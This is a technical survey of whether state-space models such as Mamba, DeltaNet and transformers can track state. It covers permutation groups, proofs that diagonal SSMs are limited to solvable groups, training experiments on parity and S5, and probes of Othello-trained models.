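The construction puts a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8, and turns each permutation into a fixed series of swaps. To swap the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. All six black moves run along a rank or a file, so a rook or a queen can make them, and the same text works whichever piece is on a8. The correct final board shows whether the rook has returned to a8, and determining that for every sequence is as hard as the S5 word problem.

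According to Merrill and colleagues, every move in the construction is legal and an ordinary game can reach the starting board, so the hardness doesn't come from having to detect illegal moves. They have to ignore draws, though, because the positions repeat. Under the current laws of chess, a game also ends once each player has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move. A swap takes six moves by each player, so even if repetitions didn't count, a real game would end after about twelve swaps.

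The result also depends on the notation. Standard notation includes the type of piece, so the rook's moves would start with R and the queens' with Q. A model could then track the rook by overwriting its stored square after each R move. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make tracking easier. Karvonen's transformers use notation that includes the piece type, but Walker and Lyons's benchmark uses notation that doesn't show which piece moves.

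### How much does depth help?

TC0 is only an upper limit, since Mamba can't solve parity at fixed precision even though parity is in TC0. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari et al., 2026) establishes exactly which groups diagonal SSMs can track. The entries of the diagonal transitions can be any complex numbers and depend on the token. Multiplying by a complex number of magnitude 1 rotates a coordinate of the state, and a number of smaller magnitude also shrinks it. The functions that compute the transition, the write and the readout can be as complicated as necessary, but precision is fixed, and the model must be correct at every sequence length.

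They prove that a single layer can track a group if and only if the group is *Abelian*, meaning that the order of the actions doesn't matter. The proof needs more than the fact that diagonal matrices commute, because the write term can still make the state depend on order. For example, writing "red" and then "blue" leaves a different state from writing "blue" and then "red".

The proof concerns one coordinate, which each action updates by h → λh + b. Suppose some action shrinks it. In a finite group, repeating an action enough times returns the world to its starting state. A long run of repetitions can therefore leave the correct answer unchanged while the coordinate converges to the same value regardless of what it held before. The model must still give the right answer afterwards, so it can do without that coordinate. A similar argument eliminates coordinates that grow or drift.

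The remaining possibilities are rotations about some centre. If two actions rotate a coordinate about different centres, some combination of them shifts it by a fixed amount, and repeating that combination makes it grow without bound. The rotations must therefore all share a centre, which means they commute and the group must be Abelian. Conversely, every finite Abelian group is a combination of counters that wrap around like clocks, and one rotating coordinate can track each counter.

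For several layers, the condition is about how the group breaks up into smaller parts. A k-layer model can track a group G if and only if there is a chain

G = G_k ⊵ G_(k-1) ⊵ … ⊵ G_1 ⊵ G_0 = {e}

where e is the action that changes nothing. Each group in the chain must be a normal subgroup of the one before it, which means that if n is in the smaller group and g in the larger one, g n g⁻¹ is also in the smaller one. This makes it possible to treat two elements of the larger group as equal when they differ only by an element of the smaller group. The result is a new group called a *factor*, written G_(i+1)/G_i, and every factor in the chain must be Abelian. Such a chain is a *subnormal series* of length k with Abelian factors, and a group that has one of any length is called *solvable*. Each layer tracks one factor, starting with G/G_(k-1) in the lowest layer, and the layers above use its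 state to reinterpret their input.

### Three, four and five objects

Three cups stand in a row in the order ABC. Let s swap the two cups on the left, and let r move every cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front. Applying r then s gives ACB, while s then r gives CBA. Because the order matters, the group of permutations of three objects, S3, is not Abelian, and one layer can't track it.

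Two layers can track the permutations of three cups, using a construction from Shakerinava and colleagues. Every permutation can be written as an optional swap of two cups, s, followed by zero, one or two applications of a cyclic shift of all three, r. The lower layer multiplies its state by −1 whenever the token includes s. The upper layer rotates its state by 120 degrees for each r, forwards if the lower layer's updated state is 1 and backwards if it is −1. Neither layer needs a write term.

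| Actions so far | Lower layer | Upper layer | Cups |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0° | ABC |
| r | 1 | 120° | CAB |
| r, then s | −1 | 120° | ACB |
| s | −1 | 0° | BAC |
| s, then r | −1 | −120° | CBA |

The transitions within each layer commute, so the model distinguishes "r, then s" from "s, then r" only because the lower layer's sign determines which way the upper layer turns.

This solution would be hard to find with a probe. The upper layer's angle alone always leaves two possibilities for which cup is in front, and the lower layer's sign alone leaves three. Even a linear probe trained on both states couldn't reliably identify the front cup, because the answer depends on the combination of sign and angle, much as a disc's colour in Othello depends on its owner and the player to move together. A model can thus track a world state perfectly even when the world state can't be read linearly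 from any single layer's recurrent state.

Four objects need three layers. (The group of their permutations is also called S4, but has nothing to do with the SSM of that name.) Let A4 be the twelve even permutations, those that consist of an even number of swaps. Let V4 be the group that contains e and the three double swaps, such as exchanging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. The chain is

S4 ⊵ A4 ⊵ V4 ⊵ {e}

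and its factors have 2, 3 and 4 elements. All three are Abelian, so three layers are enough. Two layers would require a normal Abelian subgroup N with an Abelian factor S4/N. That factor is Abelian only if N contains all of A4, and A4 isn't Abelian.

The 60 even permutations of five objects form a group called A5, which is not Abelian and has no normal subgroups except itself and {e}. S5 therefore has no chain with Abelian factors, so no number of complex diagonal layers can track it. Unlike Merrill and colleagues' theorem, this result doesn't rely on TC0 and NC1 being different, but it assumes fixed precision, while theirs lets precision grow with length. It also covers Mamba, whose real transition values between 0 and 1 are a special case of complex ones. Mamba's short convolution doesn't change the S5 result, because an additional SSM layer can perform the same computation, as Sarrof and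 colleagues show.

Diagonal models can also combine rotations with overwriting. Sarrof and colleagues prove that SSMs with complex, token-dependent transitions can represent every regular language known to be in TC0. For regular languages, complex diagonal models are therefore about as powerful as any SSM limited to TC0 can be.

### Transitions that can do more

Richer transition matrices overcome some or all of these limits, but most take more computation. In the table, d is the number of entries in the state, and work is the computation needed to apply one transition.

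| Transition | Work per token, proportional to | What one layer can track | Can fixed depth solve S5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, 0 to 1 (Mamba) | d | the last value written | no |
| Diagonal, −1 to 1 | d | also parity | no |
| Diagonal, complex | d | also any Abelian group | no |
| Product of k Householder matrices | k × d | permutations that move up to k + 1 objects at a time | yes, with k = 4 |
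| Dense, dependent on the token | d² | any finite-state machine | yes |

Dense matrices are the most direct solution. If the state starts as the list (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), and the transition for each token is the 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges the list as the token requires, the state always contains the current order of the balls. Merrill and colleagues prove that one layer of this kind can recognise any regular language. Training can still run in parallel, in a number of rounds that grows with log n, but it has to multiply transition matrices. For a state of 32 entries, multiplying two diagonal matrices takes 32 multiplications, while the standard method for dense ones takes 32³, or 32,768. Merrill and colleagues also warn that long products of matrices may make gradients vanish or explode. Their other remedy is to apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, as older recurrent networks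 do, but it is less clear how to parallelise such a model.

Householder matrices are a cheaper compromise. A generalised Householder matrix has the form

I − β v vᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, v is a vector of length 1 and β is a number. It multiplies the part of the state that lies along v by 1 − β and leaves the rest alone. With β = 2 it is a mirror reflection, and if v = (1, −1)/√2, the reflection swaps the two entries of a two-number state. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent architecture, uses one such matrix per token, but keeps β between 0 and 1. It can therefore shrink part of the state but never reflect it, and it fails at parity for the same reason as Mamba. Grazzi and colleagues double the range of β, which makes swaps possible.

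A permutation that moves k objects is a product of at most k − 1 swaps, so an arbitrary permutation of five objects takes up to four Householder matrices, one for each swap. With four per token, a single layer can solve S5 at any sequence length with fixed precision. One Householder matrix per token is enough if each token describes only one swap, or if the text spreads a complicated permutation over several tokens. In the story about Alice and Carl's coins, each trade is a single swap.

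Grazzi and colleagues give a construction for arbitrary regular languages, but it needs several layers, and in the worst case both the number of layers and their width grow exponentially with the number of states in the machine. They conjecture that far fewer layers would suffice. Part of the problem is that Householder matrices are inefficient at overwriting. Erasing a state of n entries takes n of them, whereas one diagonal matrix of zeros would be enough.

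Block-diagonal matrices, which mix entries only within small groups, are another intermediate option. Shakerinava and colleagues remark that blocks as small as 2 × 2 could in principle handle groups that aren't solvable. This requires blocks that don't commute. Mamba-3's rotations also act on pairs of entries, but all the rotations of a given pair lie in the same plane and share a centre, so they commute. They are mathematically the same as the complex diagonal transitions in the theorem.

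Commutativity also makes Mamba-3 fast. Lahoti and colleagues show that its complex-valued state is equivalent to a rotary embedding, which transformers use to mark positions by rotating vectors. Because the rotations commute, the total rotation between two tokens is the sum of the angles in between. The model can therefore rotate its write and read vectors by a running total of the angles and leave a single decay factor as the transition. This lets Mamba-3 handle parity and modular counting with little extra computation, but it still cannot track state in S5 at any fixed depth.

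Mamba-3 also keeps a decay factor below 1, but the theorem requires rotations that don't shrink the state. With a decay of 0.9999 per token, a coordinate still has about 90% of its size after 1,000 tokens, which is easily enough to read the angle. For unlimited length, the factor would have to round to 1. Another architecture, AUSSM, fixes the size of every transition entry at exactly 1, so it can rotate the state indefinitely but can't overwrite it. Its developers propose alternating its layers with Mamba layers.

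### Games that end

These impossibility results concern sequences of unlimited length, but an Othello game has at most 60 moves. In a sequence of 60 tokens, the obstacles to parity largely disappear. A count of up to 60 fits into six bits, and a readout could memorise which of the 61 counts are odd. Even the decaying state from the earlier example takes a different value at each of the 60 steps, although the last few differ by less than a thousandth.

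Sarrof and colleagues' theorem implies that some SSM with Mamba's non-negative transitions can play legal Othello without error. The number of possible games is finite, so the language of legal games can be defined by listing them all, without a repetition operator, which makes it star-free. But the theorem doesn't limit the number or width of the layers, and a model that stored the list would be impractically large. None of these theorems establishes whether a model of ordinary size can compute the board.

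Limited depth is also less restrictive in a short game. Composing 60 permutations in pairs takes six rounds, and the chess Mamba described earlier has 29 layers. But a few Mamba layers may not be able to carry out one round, since each layer must still combine partial results from distant tokens.

The positive results also don't guarantee that training will find the solutions they describe. The theorems are most useful for predicting how a trained model will fail. A model that has learned an exact update should stay accurate on sequences much longer than those it was trained on, while one that relies on a large count or a slowly fading state should get worse as the sequence grows. Parity and permutation tasks can test this, but full-length Othello games can't, because games can't run any longer.

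## Do trained models learn what the theory says they can?

A network that loses track of a permutation after 200 steps may have failed for one of three reasons. Its architecture may be unable to represent an update that works at every length. The architecture may be able to represent one, but training may not produce it. Or training may produce a solution that is accurate only on sequences about as long as the training examples. Accuracy at one length can't distinguish these explanations, so the most informative experiments train models on short sequences, test them on much longer ones, and use groups for which a theorem establishes whether an exact solution exists.

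### Depth and sequence length

Merrill and colleagues trained models on three groups of 60 elements each, so the groups differed in structure but not in the number of possible answers. Z60 is addition modulo 60, where order doesn't matter. A5 is the group of even permutations of five objects, and no fixed number of diagonal layers can track it. A4 × Z5 combines the even permutations of four objects with a counter modulo 5, which makes it solvable but not Abelian. The models had to output the running product at every token. For each sequence length, Merrill and colleagues looked for the smallest number of layers with which a model got more than 90% of test sequences entirely right.

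One layer of an ordinary recurrent network (RNN) learned all three groups at every length tested, as did one layer of IDS4, a version of S4 with a dense transition matrix that depends on the token. On A5 and A4 × Z5, transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. The transformers needed at least as many layers as the two SSMs, and often more. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares models of equal depth and width on the same groups and also reports that transformers and SSMs, unlike RNNs, can't handle A5 at arbitrary length.

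The theory predicts the failure on A5. The result on A4 × Z5 is harder to interpret because that group's word problem is in TC0, and Merrill and colleagues could not tell whether Mamba was unable to represent a fixed-depth solution or unable to learn one. Later theorems show that Mamba at fixed precision can't represent a solution that works at every sequence length, because its transitions lie between 0 and 1. The same limit applies to every group with more than one element. Two layers with complex transitions would be enough for A4 × Z5.

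The same theorem rules out an exact Mamba solution for Z60, yet Merrill and colleagues report that models needed more layers for longer sequences only on the two groups in which order matters. They trained and tested each model on sequences of the same length, so a model would have passed even if its method worked only up to that length.

### Parity and modular arithmetic

Grazzi and colleagues trained models on sequences of 3 to 40 tokens and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. They compared the usual eigenvalue range of 0 to 1 with the extended range of −1 to 1. Besides parity, the tasks included arithmetic modulo 5, where 2 − 3 − 3 × 2 equals 3. In the table, 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy. Each score is the best of three runs.

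| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Mamba, 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 0.123 |
| Mamba, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 | 0.116 |
| DeltaNet, 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 | 0.194 |
| DeltaNet, −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.260 |

Extending the range took both recurrent models from chance to perfect accuracy on parity. Extended Mamba still did badly at arithmetic, as expected, because real diagonal transitions can't count modulo 5 at any depth. DeltaNet can, because two of its reflections make a rotation. DeltaNet's median score over the three runs was 0.826, well below its best, so training didn't reliably find a solution as good as the best one. Expressions with brackets can nest without limit, so the theorems on regular languages don't cover them.

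Grazzi and colleagues note that the transformer was almost perfect within the training lengths, so its low scores mean that its solutions stopped working on longer sequences, not that it failed to learn.

Parity is easy to learn once transitions can be negative. *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) proves this for a network with random, frozen transitions and no write term. If an entry of the state has a positive transition for 0 and a negative one for 1, the entry's sign gives the parity at any input length. A network with many random entries will almost certainly have such an entry. Training then only has to fit a linear readout, and one odd and one even example are enough to do that.

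Lahoti and colleagues report that Mamba-3, which uses rotations, solves state-tracking tasks that real-valued SSMs cannot, even when those SSMs have a standard rotary embedding. A standard embedding adds the same rotation at every token, whether the token is a 0 or a 1.

### When two layers should be enough

Shakerinava and colleagues tested whether training finds the multi-layer solutions they had proved exist. They trained models on sequences of up to 60 tokens, starting with length 2, and tested them on up to 1,000. For each model and group, they tried 27 combinations of state size and learning-rate settings with three random seeds each, and kept the best result. The table gives the longest test length at which accuracy was above 90%, first for one layer and then for two. A dash means the model didn't reach 90% at any length of 100 or more.

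| Group | Mamba | Mamba, −1 to 1 | AUSSM | Simplified AUSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 (parity) | – / – | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 200 | 160 / 1000 |
| C6 | – / – | – / – | 940 / 100 | 240 / 240 |
| C24 | – / – | – / – | 260 / 160 | 240 / 300 |
| C60 | – / – | – / – | 240 / – | 300 / 260 |
| C2 × C4 | – / – | – / 360 | 200 / – | 140 / 160 |
| C3 × C6 | – / – | – / – | 200 / 200 | 500 / 260 |
| S3 | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |
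| A4 | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| A5 | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |

C6 is counting modulo 6, C2 × C4 is a pair of counters, and C60 is another name for Z60. AUSSM is the architecture described earlier whose transitions are pure rotations. The simplified version omits the write term and step size because, in theory, tracking a group requires neither.

The dashes have different causes. Original Mamba can't represent an exact solution for any of these groups. Mamba with negative transitions learned exactly the groups the theory allows, which are parity with one layer and C2 × C4 with two. All the other groups involve counting modulo 3, which requires complex eigenvalues. One layer of AUSSM also matched the theory, learning all six Abelian groups and none of the others.

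The two-layer AUSSM results on S3 and A4 are failures of training. Both groups have a chain of length two with Abelian factors, and the sign-and-angle construction for three cups is an explicit two-layer solution for S3. When Shakerinava and colleagues initialized the model near that solution, it learned S3 and stayed accurate on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Gradient descent can therefore converge to the solution from nearby, but it did not reach it from an ordinary initialization. One-layer RNNs learned both S3 and A4 and stayed accurate up to length 1,000, so the training data were not the problem.

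RNNs also failed on A5, C60 and C3 × C6 here, although their architecture can represent all three. Merrill and colleagues' one-layer RNN had learned A5, but they didn't test it on sequences longer than those it trained on.

Networks with richer transitions show the same gap between theory and training. *DeltaProduct* (2025) studies a version of DeltaNet that applies several Householder matrices per token, and proves that two layers of DeltaNet with one matrix per token can solve S3. In training, two layers did poorly, and DeltaNet needed three to learn S3. It didn't learn S4 or S5 even with five layers. A single layer learned S3 with two matrices per token and S5 with four, and extrapolated from 128 tokens to longer sequences. Models whose eigenvalues could not be negative failed even at the training length, however many matrices they had.

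In both studies, computations split over two layers were harder to learn than those that fit in one. This isn't a general rule, since two-layer Mamba with negative transitions did learn C2 × C4, but it is a reason to be cautious about Mamba-3 on permutation tasks. Mamba-3's rotations, like AUSSM's, let two layers represent S3 in theory, but that doesn't guarantee that training will find the solution.

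### Solutions that wear out

AUSSM can represent addition modulo 60 exactly, yet the trained one-layer model fell below 90% accuracy on sequences somewhere beyond length 240. Small errors in the learned rotations could explain this. If one coordinate represents the 60 possible answers as equally spaced angles, neighbouring answers are 6 degrees apart. An error of 0.01 degrees per token, always in the same direction, adds up to 3 degrees after 300 tokens, which puts the state halfway to a neighbouring answer.

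Grazzi and colleagues saw something similar in an S5 model with a freely learned 32 × 32 transition matrix for each token. The model had ample capacity, since 5 × 5 matrices are enough for an exact solution, but in some set-ups its accuracy fell quickly beyond a certain length. They suspect that the matrices slightly shrank or stretched the state, so that parts of it vanished or exploded after many multiplications.

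In their other S5 runs, accuracy depended heavily on what each token described. When every token was a single swap or no change, one layer of extended DeltaNet, which allows negative eigenvalues, learned the task fully, while five layers of standard DeltaNet generalised only slightly beyond the training length. When the inputs also included permutations of three objects, all models did worse, although five layers of extended DeltaNet still generalised well. When each token could be any permutation, every model's accuracy dropped to zero before length 30. With three blank tokens added after each permutation, five layers of extended DeltaNet worked up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations, though one of the three runs failed. Mamba did poorly on every version of the task, with or without negative eigenvalues.

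### How transformers track permutations

Accuracy doesn't show what a successful model computes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) investigated this in transformers in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations from S3 and S5 and trained models to predict the order of the objects after each permutation. Most experiments started from Pythia, a family of open language models already trained on text. They found that the models typically learned one of two procedures.

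The *associative algorithm* multiplies the permutations in pairs, like the circuit for S5 described earlier, with one round per layer. It works because (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4) is the same as a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4. With eight permutations, it proceeds as follows:

| Layer | Stored at token 2 | Stored at token 4 | Stored at token 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | a_2 | a_4 | a_8 |
| 1 | a_1 a_2 | a_3 a_4 | a_7 a_8 |
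| 2 | a_1 a_2 | a_1 … a_4 | a_5 … a_8 |
| 3 | a_1 a_2 | a_1 … a_4 | a_1 … a_8 |

Each extra layer doubles the number of permutations the model can combine, so 100 permutations need seven layers. Until the last step, token 8 stores the combined effect of the most recent permutations, not the current order of the objects. This effect is the same whatever order the objects were in before those permutations.

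The *parity-associative algorithm* first works out whether the number of swaps is even or odd. This takes only a few layers, because the model can count the odd permutations without tracking their order. The parity rules out half of the possible answers, leaving three of six for S3 and 60 of 120 for S5. A pairwise procedure like the one above then finds the correct answer among those left.

Li, Guo and Andreas distinguished associative from parity-associative models by training linear probes on the residual stream at each layer. One probe predicted the current order of the objects, and the other predicted only the parity of that order. In both kinds of model, the accuracy of the order probe rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the sequence length that the model has solved. The parity probe reached high accuracy in the early layers of parity-associative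 models, but in associative models it failed at every layer or succeeded only at the last.

They also ran interventions. They changed the first permutation of a sequence, which changed the correct final answer. They then ran the altered sequence but replaced the activations at the first t tokens of one layer with those from the original run. To measure the effect, they used the difference between two log-probabilities:

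LD = log p(original answer) − log p(altered answer)

share restored = (LD_patched − LD_altered) / (LD_original − LD_altered)

A share of 1 means the patch fully restored the original prediction. In the eight-permutation example, information about a_1 is at token 2 after layer 1, at token 4 after layer 2 and at token 8 after layer 3. The patch must therefore cover twice as many tokens at each successive layer, and associative models showed this pattern.

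In parity-associative models, the result depended on whether the original and altered answers had the same parity. If they did, patching showed the associative pattern. If they didn't, a patch in the deeper layers also had to include the last token, because parity information had already reached that token. When the two cases were averaged, patching in one region restored only about half of the effect.

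The probes and interventions always indicated the same procedure for a given model. Attention heads, the units that look up earlier tokens, also supported the classification. Some heads in parity-associative models focused on odd permutations, but none in associative models did. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that these signatures are necessary for each procedure but don't prove that a model follows it exactly.

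They found no sign that any model updated the order one permutation at a time. They also didn't find a fully parallel solution, even for S3, where one exists at constant depth. Models that used the associative algorithm generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did, but both kinds deteriorated sharply beyond a certain length, usually close to the training length. In parity-associative models, the predicted parity stayed correct on longer sequences than the predicted order did.

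The order of the training data alone could determine which algorithm a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm and randomly initialised ones the parity-associative algorithm, while GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Training on parity first made models more likely to learn the parity-associative algorithm. A transformer's success on permutations therefore doesn't determine which intermediate quantities a probe will find.

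### Inside a linear recurrent network

No published study appears to have trained Mamba on a permutation task and probed its recurrent state for the running product. The closest evidence comes from models related to DeltaNet, and is more about their transition matrices than the contents of their states.

*DeltaProduct* examines a one-layer model that learned S4, the group of permutations of four objects, using two Householder matrices per token. The general theorem uses three, but two are enough here because the 24 permutations correspond to the 24 rotations of a cube, which permute its four long diagonals, and any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. If the model used this shortcut, both matrices should be reflections, which requires β = 2, and their directions should lie in a three-dimensional space. One of the layer's heads, which are recurrences that run in parallel,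 matched both predictions. Its β values were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and three dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in its directions.

This is good evidence that the head updates its state by rotation. If the state preserves the whole rotation matrix R, a linear probe could identify the current permutation. For each candidate rotation Q, the probe would multiply the matching entries of Q and R and add up the products. This score is linear in the state and is highest when Q equals R. An experiment would still have to show that the trained state contains enough of R for this to work.

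In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) examined a 280-million-parameter DeltaNet, with negative eigenvalues, that had learned S5 from traces of running code. Head 3 in layer 12 was the only head in the network that consistently set β to about 2, and its directions occupied a much smaller space than those of any other head. The researchers then scaled down β in one head of that layer at a time, until that head's eigenvalues could no longer be negative. The model's accuracy fell substantially when they changed head 3 and stayed the same when they changed any other head.

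The model therefore depends on head 3, but perhaps not only on its reflections. In DeltaNet, β also controls how strongly a token writes to the state, so scaling β down weakens both the reflections and the writes. Editing the state without changing the transitions would test more directly whether the head stores the current permutation.

For diagonal SSMs, the theory implies specific patterns in the recurrent state. In a Mamba with negative transitions that has learned parity, an entry of the state should change sign at every 1. In a two-layer complex model initialized near the known solution for S3, the lower layer's state should contain a sign and the upper layer's an angle. Li, Guo and Andreas found a similar arrangement in the single residual stream of parity-associative transformers trained on S3, where the six possible orderings of three items lie at the corners of a triangular prism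 and parity varies along its axis.

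## Does a Mamba trained on Othello keep track of the board?

The earliest attempt to train a Mamba on Othello appears to be othello_mamba, a 2024 code repository. Its developer, alxndrTL, describes it as "Evaluating the Mamba architecture on the Othello game". According to the library documentation copied in Ecosyste.ms' *mamba.py* entry, the repository can train a Mamba or a Jamba hybrid from scratch and swap in a transformer for comparison. Neither description includes a legal-move rate or a board probe, so they don't show how the experiment turned out.

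*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) contains the main published results. Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games and holding out another 3.8 million. Their Mamba has 24 layers, a width of 768, a state dimension of 16 and convolutions four tokens wide. Each layer's recurrent state contains 24,576 numbers, or about 240 for every bit needed to describe an Othello board. The 24 convolutions together reach back 72 tokens, further than the longest game, so in principle this Mamba could pass along the whole list of moves without using its recurrent states.

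Mamba, Mamba-2 and the transformer each ranked a legal move first 99.9% of the time. An LSTM, an older gated recurrent network, did so 99.6% of the time, and a plain RNN 99.2%. This test is lenient because a network can pass it by finding one legal move, even if it is wrong about much of the board.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues' main test fine-tunes the whole network on a small new task and checks how it generalises, without examining its activations. With only a few examples, many rules fit the data equally well, and a learner's tendency to favour some of them is its *inductive bias*. If a network generalises based on the board position, it should give the same answer for two games that reach the same position through different move sequences.

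Three Othello openings illustrate the idea:

- Opening 1: F5 D6 C3 D3 C4
- Opening 2: F5 D6 C4 D3 C3
- Opening 3: F5 D6 C4 D3 C5

Openings 1 and 2 reach the same board, and opening 3 reaches a different one. But opening 2's moves look more like opening 3's, because the first four are identical.

Suppose a researcher gives each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tunes the network on some labelled games, and records its predictions for these three openings. Four rounds with fresh labels might go as follows:

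| Round | Opening 1 | Opening 2 | Opening 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Openings 1 and 2 get the same prediction in three rounds out of four. The pairs with different boards, 1 with 3 and 2 with 3, agree in five cases out of eight. The two scores come from these two rates:

R-IB (respecting state) = share of agreement between games with the same board

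D-IB (distinguishing state) = 1 − share of agreement between games with different boards

Two independent random labels agree half the time, so even a perfect network would get only 0.5 on the second score. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They don't give the formula, but the natural choice is 2 × agreement − 1 for R-IB and 2 × (1 − agreement) for D-IB. With these formulas, the example scores 0.5 on R-IB and 0.75 on D-IB.

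Neither score means much alone. A network that always answers 1 gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while one that flips a coin for every game gets an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1. On this scale, the scores add up to 1 for any network whose predictions agree as often on different boards as on identical ones, so R-IB + D-IB − 1 is 0 for a network that ignores the board and 1 for a perfect one.

### Scores on Othello and on a line

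Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on 100 sets of labels, with 100 labelled examples in each. They compared networks pretrained on next-token prediction with networks that learned the same small tasks from random weights.

They also used a much simpler world, which they call a lattice. An agent starts at the left end of a line of five positions and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put, without stepping off the line. A Mamba can represent an exact solution because tracking a bounded position on legal sequences requires no modular counting. The "combined" columns contain R-IB + D-IB − 1, calculated from the published scores.

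| Network | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB | Othello combined | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Lattice combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, untrained | 0.228 | 0.990 | 0.22 | 0.346 | 0.749 | 0.10 |
| RNN, pretrained | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.43 | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.38 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.438 | 0.681 | 0.12 | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.17 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.563 | 0.610 | 0.17 | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.70 |
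| Transformer, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 0.55 | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.01 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 | 0.33 | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.16 |
| Mamba, untrained | 0.303 | 0.929 | 0.23 | 0.260 | 0.771 | 0.03 |
| Mamba, pretrained | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.41 | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.44 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.468 | 0.896 | 0.36 | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.03 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.653 | 0.694 | 0.35 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.48 |

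On the lattice, pretraining helped every network, and the recurrent ones gained the most. Vafa and colleagues report that all the networks did well on lines of two or three positions and worse on longer ones, and that the transformer consistently ranked last.

The Othello results are less clear. Pretraining raised Mamba's combined score from 0.23 to 0.41, left Mamba-2's unchanged and lowered the transformer's. After pretraining, Mamba made the same prediction for two games about 84% of the time when their boards matched and 64% of the time when they differed. For a perfect network, these rates would be 100% and 50%. With 500 labelled examples instead of 100, the combined score rose somewhat, to 0.52 for Mamba and 0.53 for Mamba-2, although there are no untrained baselines at that size.

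### What the Othello probe can detect

The untrained transformer's good score is suspicious because the model had never seen a game before fine-tuning. The choice of test games is a likely explanation.

In a random sample of Othello games, two games that reach the same board almost always consist of the same moves in a different order. Vafa and colleagues worried that a network could exploit this by tracking only which moves had occurred. To prevent this, they picked one board that many ten-move openings reach and tested on 210 openings that all play the same ten squares in different orders. A network that tracks only which squares are occupied can't distinguish the finished openings.

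But the test also includes each opening after one move, two moves and so on, which gives 2,100 sequences. Sequences of different lengths always produce boards with different numbers of occupied squares, and only about a tenth of the pairs have equal lengths. A rule that ignored the colours of the discs would still give the same answer whenever two boards are equal, so its R-IB would be 1. It could confuse different boards only when their sequences had equal lengths, so its D-IB would be at least about 0.9.

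A high score would therefore not have shown that a network computes flips. The low scores are still informative, and in a way more damaging, because Mamba's R-IB of 0.682 means its predictions often changed with the order of the moves, when predictions based only on a list of occupied squares would not have changed.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by the moves they allow. Different boards can allow exactly the same moves. For example, if a row of four squares begins with an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, Black can play on the empty square on its turn because that traps the white disc. The colour of the disc on the fourth square doesn't affect whether this move is legal, although it may matter later along another line.

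To look for this grouping, they fine-tuned pretrained Mamba models to output the whole board. The predicted boards were often wrong, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true board. They conclude that the model recovers "enough of" the board to determine the legal moves.

Exact reconstruction is a strict standard, however. A model that gets each square right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 64 right only 53% of the time. Linear probes reached 99.6% per square on Othello-GPT, which would give 77% under the same assumption. A model can therefore get many boards wrong while getting almost every square right, and some of the wrong squares won't affect which moves are legal.

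Vafa and colleagues also split D-IB by whether two different boards allow the same moves:

| Network | Othello, same legal moves | Othello, different legal moves | Lattice, same legal moves | Lattice, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.844 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.710 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 | 0.764 | 0.933 |
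| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 | 0.778 | 0.920 |

Every network is worse at telling boards apart when they allow the same moves. Mamba's predictions agree about 76% of the time for different boards with the same legal moves, compared with 64% for boards with different legal moves and 84% for identical boards.

Legal moves can explain only a small part of the poor Othello scores, though. Mamba's D-IB is 0.728 over all pairs of different boards and 0.729 over the pairs whose legal moves differ. The figures are so close that pairs with the same legal moves are almost certainly very rare, at most about 1% of the total. Mamba therefore also confuses boards that allow different moves, and those pairs account for nearly all of the shortfall. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, so a network that generalised by overall similarity might produce the same pattern.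 Comparing pairs that differ on the same number of squares would separate the two explanations.

A network that plays well throughout the game must store more than the current legal moves. On the five-position line, positions 2 and 3 allow the same three actions. Two steps to the right take the agent from 2 to 4 or from 3 to 5, and a further step right is illegal only at 5. A Mamba that gives the correct set of legal actions at every step must therefore distinguish 2 from 3 in its recurrent states or convolution windows, even while both positions allow the same actions. A high rate of legal top predictions doesn't guarantee this, since a network could rank "stay" first at every step. The same reasoning applies to any two Othello boards from which some identical sequence of moves would lead to different sets of legal moves.

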